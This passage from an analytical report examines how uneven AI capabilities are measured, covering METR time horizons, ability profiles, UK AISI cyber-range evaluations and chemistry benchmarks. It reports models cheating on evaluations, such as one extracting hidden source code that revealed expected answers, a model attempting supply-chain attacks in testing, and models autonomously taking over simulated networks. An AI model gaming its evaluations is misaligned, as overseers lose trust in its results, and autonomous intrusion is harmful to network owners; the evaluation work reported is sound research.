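Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 (roughly the average on METR's own tasks). A two-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −0.6 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. This horizon is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings below 60 minutes, which is about 12 minutes.

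The same calculation for 99% reliability gives about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Epoch AI made a similar extrapolation from an hour-long horizon and got less than a minute. It considers the formula unreliable that far from 50%, but thinks the threshold has a large enough effect to explain why people still do many short tasks themselves.

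A model's abilities are uneven even among tasks of similar length in one domain, so a 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

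### METR's comparison across domains

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same unit to nine existing benchmarks, using scores that others had mostly already published. The difficulty was finding out how long people take, since few benchmarks record it. METR's human times came from very different sources:

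| Benchmark | What it covers | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research tasks | Timed professionals; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
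| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | The average of two experts' recorded times |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | A researcher who timed himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | An assumed division of the three-hour exam among 15 questions |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | Lengths of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
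| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving | Distance, converted at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR estimated both the horizon and the slope where it had scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels. When it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. On METR's own suite, the estimates from this shortcut were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

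In science, mathematics and software, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. This is consistent with a fifty-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each.

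Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper reports them in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of an image of it. A model could therefore reason well through an hour-long task in text and still fail a two-minute task that requires clicking, and METR's data cannot separate the possible causes.

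For driving, METR used a different method, based on reports of disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. The reports came from a website that combines surveys and tracking apps. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, on average *k* minutes apart, a car's chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance is 50% when *t* is *k* × ln 2, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or roughly 50%, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

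Tesla's system is built only for driving, so its record shows that driving improved more slowly than software, but not whether any general-purpose model improved at both. It may also be a poor guide to other specialized driving systems, because owners may turn it on mainly where they expect it to work well, and METR thought that Waymo, which didn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead.

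The other trend lines don't follow a single model either. METR kept only the models that set a new record on each benchmark, so the leading model in mathematics could be different from the leading model in computer use. Some OSWorld entries also paired the main model with a smaller one that located items on the screen. The study compares the best systems in each domain, which is weaker evidence that capabilities coexist in one system than testing the same model in every domain would be.

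### Measurements since July 2025

The software figures in that study are now far out of date. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on which GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

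The gap in computer use was still wide in mid-2026. Tasks in the original OSWorld took people a median of about two minutes, while those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take up to six hours. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that annotators expected to take under 45 minutes, 4.8% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. If a typical task in the shortest group takes 20 to 30 minutes, METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of five to eight minutes. That is 40 to 60 times shorter than the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model.

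Later models may have closed much of this gap. Journal du Net reports Anthropic's own figure of 81.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.0, against 73.5% for Astra. But the benchmark also has a partial score for unfinished tasks, and if the September figures include it, they overstate the improvement over GPT-5.5's completion rates.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Models still did worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can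 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. That figure is third-hand, but a horizon of that length would fit METR's earlier trend.

Results from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of its research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these two figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a slope of about 0.46 and a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The slope is close to METR's, but the horizon is just over a twentieth of a working week.

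Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do in practice. The comparison isn't exact. OpenAI's agents may have used several models, and its time estimates presumably assume researchers who know the company's code, whereas METR times outsiders, who take longer because they start without context. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. These differences could account for much of the gap, but they also make METR's horizons a poor guide to what a model can do inside a particular workplace.

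Success depended on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. All of these tasks are part of AI research, so a single horizon for that field would hide large differences between them.

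### Where human time is a poor measure

The formula works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and questions about longer videos are only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolates that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. This clearly doesn't mean that the model could do 16 hours of a person's work.

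METR considered two explanations. People can skip to the relevant part of a video, so its length is a poor estimate of the human time. Long videos might also contain a lot of irrelevant material. To test the second explanation, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions whose designers had marked the relevant segments. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps, because each question still concerns only a few moments. METR excludes a benchmark when the slope is below 0.25 for most models.

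Another problem is that many human times are guesses. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. Experts can misjudge such times. For the financial modelling tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional's estimates averaged 12.5 hours, but analysts took more than 18. An error of that size, about half a doubling, matters little for a fifty-fold gap between domains, but it matters more when two domains differ by a factor of two or when someone claims that progress has recently sped up.

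Current models have also nearly saturated even the enlarged task suite, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Four months later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, which added to the uncertainty.

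New tasks change the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models on the old and new METR suites. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The difference is modest and the sample is small, but the change of suite could account for part of any apparent acceleration. Costa also found that METR had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record of AI progress. Other organisations, including the AI Security Institute for cyber tasks, have begun to use the unit, but errors in METR's methods could still affect much of the evidence.

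### Profiles of ability

A different approach is to score a model on several abilities and compare the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, split among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Assessors test the skills with questions like those in human test batteries and add up the points.

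| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, while long-term memory and speed did not change. Comparing two models can't establish what caused this, but it does show that some abilities can improve greatly while others don't improve at all. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which chooses among models, so the GPT-5 scores describe a product rather than one set of weights.

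The total shows none of this, since a model with 5.7 points for every ability would also score 57%. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved new theorems would score no higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and specialised economic know-how, so the scores don't support direct conclusions about driving or laboratory work.

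ADeLe, a method first released in early 2025, starts with the questions instead. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using experts' descriptions of what each level requires. The scales include reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge and "volume", which represents how long a task would take a person. ADeLe estimates a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as the demands rise. The ADeLe Team argues that this avoids a weakness of factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that every model in the sample has or every model lacks.

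The team profiled 15 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama, and used the profiles to predict which questions each would answer correctly. On kinds of task the team had held back, the predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%. The team considers a single time horizon a much weaker predictor than all 18 scales together. But the models are now old, and ADeLe's first version did not cover images or physical action.

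*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) rated nearly 20,000 benchmark questions in a similar way and profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. The profiles had much the same shape. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were strongest, while planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects were weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 on a logarithmic scale and the next-highest model scored 2.37. Differences in knowledge and language were smaller. The results fit the idea that models from different developers share strengths and weaknesses, but they also show that one ability can advance well ahead of the rest.

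Prunty and colleagues also had to decide how abilities combine when a task requires several. The choice makes a large difference for a jagged model. Suppose that a model's language ability is three units above what a task demands and its planning ability is two units below. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin is +0.5 and the chance of success is about 62%. Their rule gives more weight to the weakest ability, which lowers the chance to about 21% (both figures leave out a constant that their statistical model estimates). They chose this rule because it recovered the profiles of simulated models well, but they have not yet shown that real tasks follow it.

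Comparisons between abilities in these profiles are less reliable than comparisons between models. The average estimate for factual knowledge was 5.6, but no question demanded more than level 4, so estimates above that level are extrapolations. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as hard as level 4 on another. A model that scores 2 on planning and 4 on language is therefore not necessarily better at language, let alone twice as good.

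### Humans as the ruler

Jaggedness is unevenness relative to human abilities, so it depends partly on which humans set the standard. For the AIME mathematics exam, METR's standard was a hypothetical person who would score about 10 out of 15, roughly among the top 250 competitors in the United States. A stronger competitor would finish sooner, which would give the same model a shorter time horizon. In software, the standard for METR's own tasks was people new to the code, while the standard for SWE-bench Verified was estimated times for engineers who already knew it. Some of the differences between domains may therefore come from the choice of people.

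A more basic objection is that whatever serves as the standard on such a scale will look even, and whatever is measured against it will look uneven. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and two minutes in computer use. If that model were the standard, its profile would be flat by definition, and people would look unusually good at computer use. Epoch AI relays a related example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. By a rough conversion from playing strength, chess programs in the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. Those horizons were long because people calculate chess moves slowly, and they were not a sign that machines would soon do a day's work in other domains.

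The objection holds for levels but applies less to growth. If changing the measure multiplies every horizon in a domain by the same constant, the doubling time stays the same, so Tesla's driving system would still have improved more slowly than the best software models. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the harder problem that no known scale of AI capability has equal units. Doubling a horizon from one minute to two may be a bigger or smaller advance than doubling it from one hour to two. In that case, comparing growth rates between domains is also doubtful, and only the order of models within each domain is reliable.

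Even without a common scale across tests, the ranking of models on each test can show that their abilities are uneven. In Journal du Net's table, Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 on scientific command-line work by 64.6% to 58.7%, but trails it on computer use by 73.5% to 81.8%. If these differences aren't due to noise or unequal harnesses, the models' abilities differ in kind as well as amount, because no order-preserving rescaling of the scores would put one model ahead on both tests.

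Human performance is a sensible standard for someone deciding whether to give a person's job to a model, because the person is the alternative. A test of whether capabilities coexist in one system can set each domain's threshold in that domain's own units, so it doesn't need a common scale.

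## Cyber-offence: what the tests measure and what models do

Cyber-offence means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to gain access or control without permission. It is the closest of the four domains to the programming tasks used to measure most time horizons. A coding model's success at cyber-offence is therefore weaker evidence that capabilities bundle together broadly than success at driving would be.

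### Four kinds of test

Testers use four kinds of test, each closer to a real attack than the last. The first uses questions to check whether a model can explain or recognise facts about security. The second is an isolated challenge, which specialists call "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of text in a small, deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to retrieve it. In the third, the model has to find flaws in real software. The fourth uses a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, in which the model has to work its way from a starting point to a distant goal.

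| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A cheap check on facts and concepts | Whether the model can act on what it knows |
| Isolated challenges | A working result that software can score | Linking many steps; deciding where to look |
| Flaws in real software | Code that nobody simplified for a test | Reaching the software, and what to do afterwards |
| Cyber ranges | Hours of planning and action across a network | Usually a security team, real users and the clutter of a real company |

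The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started with chat-based probing in 2023 and added harder tests as models improved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 isolated tasks at four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Expert tasks typically require ten or more years of experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025.

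No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, a year later, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of these tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them. An earlier AISI post had put Mythos Preview at 73%.

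Descriptions of old flaws in real software may be in a model's training data, which makes tests that use those flaws harder to interpret. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays OpenAI's figures, gives 39.0% for a version of the benchmark rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra may have memorised some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Memorisation can't fully explain Astra's abilities, because Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it also found exploitable zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in browsers and operating systems.

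### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its first ranges because isolated challenges test one skill at a time. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model works through a simple scaffold with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

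In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. GPT-5.5 soon finished too, in two of ten attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), though AISI later put the figure at three of ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts.

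One checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other in six, which is not a clear difference. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Small improvements in reliability per step can still make a big difference on a long chain. If every step has the same chance of success and a single failure ends the run, a model with 90% reliability per step would finish a 32-step chain in only about 3% of runs. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of runs, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. This is a simplification, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it shows how a model can look competent on single tasks and still almost never complete an attack.

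Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the result is little evidence of how skilled it was with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

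### Zero Energy

Both ranges contain weaknesses planted by their designers. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary relayed in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

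The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Testers told the model to obtain the administrator's credential for the research section and gave it no hints.

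| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The times are how long the models ran, so they are not comparable with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones. Twelve successes in twelve runs is also compatible with a true success rate somewhat below 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

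Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It matters for judging the result because the network had no planted path, so a model that only followed familiar procedures would have had none to follow.

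However, the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside, though they still had no login details. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. These flaws made the Astra models' task easier, but they don't explain why those models succeeded and Sol did not, if all three faced the same network.

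### The cyber time horizon

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using the same unit as METR. It bases these estimates on its isolated challenges because it has too few ranges to fit a curve. More than a third of the task lengths come from timed completions by experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

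In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

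By then the suite was too easy to locate a horizon, because the fitted curve needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Their horizons could therefore be far longer than any task in the suite, so the upper error bars in AISI's estimates are large.

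The token limit had postponed this problem by holding scores down. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of current leading models from roughly two hours to 14, though the higher figure is extrapolated beyond the longest task. Growth also looks faster at the higher limit. The trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. This shortens the doubling time by more than a third, so published doubling times depend partly on the token limit the testers chose.

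### What moves a score besides the model

A small token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the time a person would take on a task multiplied the fewest tokens any agent needed by about 1.6 to 2. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across AISI's isolated tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. A model that fails under a tight limit might have succeeded with more tokens.

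The number of attempts changes the meaning of a score too. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $100 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $333. That figure may be the one that matters to someone attacking many organisations at once. It understates the cost of attacking one particular company, because a test range resets after each attempt, whereas a real failure can alert the defenders.

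A model that starts inside a network skips the first part of an attack. AISI's ranges generally begin with the attacker having some access, and the misconfiguration in Zero Energy put the models further into the network than planned. The state of the target also matters. In the work behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had done to the same system.

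None of the published AISI ranges had active defenders. Zero Energy's automated protection ran without a security team to investigate alerts, and the earlier ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, a model that never made a technical mistake would still finish only 19% of the time.

AISI tests models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what the weights can do, but customers use the models with safeguards on. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests without safeguards are a closer guide to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven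 months on its cyber tests.

Most of these conditions bias estimates of models' ability in a known direction, but cheating is harder to account for. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. It is also hard to define on a cyber range, because real attackers exploit openings that designers overlooked.

### One capability or several?

A cyberattack draws on at least four abilities: reading and writing code, knowing how systems work, planning a sequence of steps, and persisting through errors for hours. If cyber-offence were a single capability, models with similar scores on isolated challenges should get about equally far on a cyber range (a simulated network).

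Models that do well on isolated tasks don't always do well on multi-step attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's isolated tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones, a multi-step cyber range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the isolated tasks and kept pace with it on the range until step 11, then stalled. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports more generally that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes.

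These results suggest that planning and persistence are partly separate from technical skill, but the evidence from ranges is limited because AISI has few of them. AISI also notes that when a run stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing. Testers could check by giving the model that step as a separate challenge. If the model solved it, the problem on the range was probably planning or persistence.

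Models' persistence seems to have improved quickly since late 2025. Older models gained little from longer runs because they lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onward could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Old and new models were compared using the same type of scaffold, so much of the improvement probably comes from the models themselves. According to The Decoder, AISI, like Anthropic, regards hacking skill as a by-product of more general gains, but test scores cannot settle whether general gains transfer to hacking in this way.

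A clearer split appears in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which scores separate skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion, or avoiding detection, hardly changed between Sol, which never solved the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run. At least one part of cyber-offence can therefore stay about the same while a model gets much better at the rest. The table also shows that isolated tests can reveal little about long attacks, since Sol scored 94% and 85% on such tests but zero on Zero Energy. The parts of cyber-offence usually seem to improve together, with evasion as the main known exception.

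### From a range to a defended network

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can do either of two things without human help: find and develop working zero-day attacks of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it released the model with its first Critical rating.

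Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers consider the Zero Energy results support for the Critical rating of both Astra models. The results fit the second route well, since the models received only a goal and had to invent their own approach. They provide little evidence about the first route, which concerns many real systems. There is also disagreement over how well defended the targets have to be. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Zero Energy was designed to be "hardened", but it had protections switched off, updates missing and a misconfigured router. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy falls between an ordinary company network and a fully hardened one.

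Real networks are larger than Zero Energy, and most rely on cloud services that the range didn't include, so these results don't show how a model would perform against those services. But real companies also have old machines, careless users and years of accumulated mistakes, which give an attacker more openings than a small, clean simulation does. The most serious gap is that the range had no security team, because Irregular's evasion scores give no reason to think that Astra is much better than Sol at staying hidden.

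The AI Security Institute also had several models attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. This shows that the skill carries over to systems that were not built as tests, although finding a weakness for a cooperative owner is easier than exploiting it against a defender who is trying to stop the attack. Actual intrusions, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, are more direct evidence than either purpose-built tests or this exercise.

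The range results indicate that once the best models have a foothold in a small company network with good but imperfect protection and nobody watching, they can reliably take it over on their own for a few hundred dollars. The results do not establish that a model could get into such a network from outside or outlast a competent security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both inside and outside the network.

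## Chemistry: knowledge, laboratory work and hazardous uses

Unlike cyber-offence, chemistry happens partly outside the computer. "The model can do chemistry" may mean that it answers chemistry questions, plans a synthesis (a series of reactions that makes a chosen compound), runs laboratory instruments through software, or helps a person succeed at the bench. A student who can describe how chemists make aspirin may still fail to make a usable product in the lab, and models could have the same gap between knowledge and practice.

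### Answering chemistry questions

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions for comparing language models with chemists. The team compiled 1,039 by hand, from sources such as university exams, and generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question. All but 244 of the questions are multiple choice. Molecules appear as SMILES strings, lines of text that represent their structure.

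Nineteen chemists answered a subset of 236 questions. The team invited colleagues to take part, according to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the research group's leader. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were working towards a PhD and two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral job. For some questions they could search the web or use chemical drawing software, but they could not consult a language model or another person. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got almost twice as many questions right as the best chemist.

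The questions covered many specialities, which favours a model trained on a wide range of text. Such a model could outscore every chemist overall and still do worse than a toxicologist on toxicology. Some questions also depended on memorised rules. On a sample from a German certification exam in chemicals law, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists 3%, probably because few chemists memorise regulations.

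Models did poorly on some other questions. o1-preview answered only 22% of questions correctly when asked how many signals a compound would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard method for identifying molecules. However, the chemists saw a drawing of each compound, while the model had to work out its symmetry from the text string. Models also often did no better than guessing when predicting which of two molecules drug-company chemists would prefer. The models' accuracy did not depend on a molecule's complexity, so Mirza and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on similarity to molecules in their training data than on reasoning about structure.

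Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that frontier models outperform human chemists on average. This claim comes from the ChemBench paper, so it describes models from 2024, and the index gives no newer scores. The index also presents the comparison as covering more than 2,700 questions, although the chemists answered only 236. The claim probably still holds for newer models on exam-style questions.

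In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 organic chemistry questions that require a short answer rather than a multiple-choice selection. Three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 50% to 57% right, while non-reasoning models got 3% to 7%. More reasoning also significantly improved performance on every type of task. This is some evidence that general improvements in reasoning also raise chemistry scores.

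Several models now perform about equally well on some of these tests. *ChemExplain* (2026) has 1,180 questions on explanatory reasoning, with images of molecular structures. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored about 78%. They seem to use the images, since removing the images cut Sonnet's score on a 600-question subset from 74% to 20.5%.

Models score lower when questions are more like research. In *FrontierScience* (2026), which covers physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on research tasks. Chemistry was the models' best subject in both sets, so a particular weakness in chemistry does not explain the low research score.

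### Planning a synthesis

Planning a chemical synthesis requires choosing a route and judging whether each reaction will work under the available conditions. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) asked several models how to make seven known compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5. No model working from memory gave a correct route to ibuprofen. With web search, GPT-4 reached the pass mark of 3 for ibuprofen and scored 5 in every trial for aspirin and paracetamol. Much of the task was therefore finding and adapting published procedures.

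A chemistry plan is hard to grade without trying it. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, a 2024 paper, compared GPT-4 with and without specialised chemistry software. Expert chemists and a language model both assessed the answers. The language model checked only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was correct, so it could approve a plan that would fail in the laboratory.

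In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) avoided this problem by using unpublished results from the laboratory of their company, onepot AI. They first asked 800 basic questions about single molecules, such as how many rings each contained, and the best models averaged about 96%. They then gave 12 models the ingredients and conditions for 640 reactions of eight types. Half of the reactions had worked, and the models had to identify which ones.

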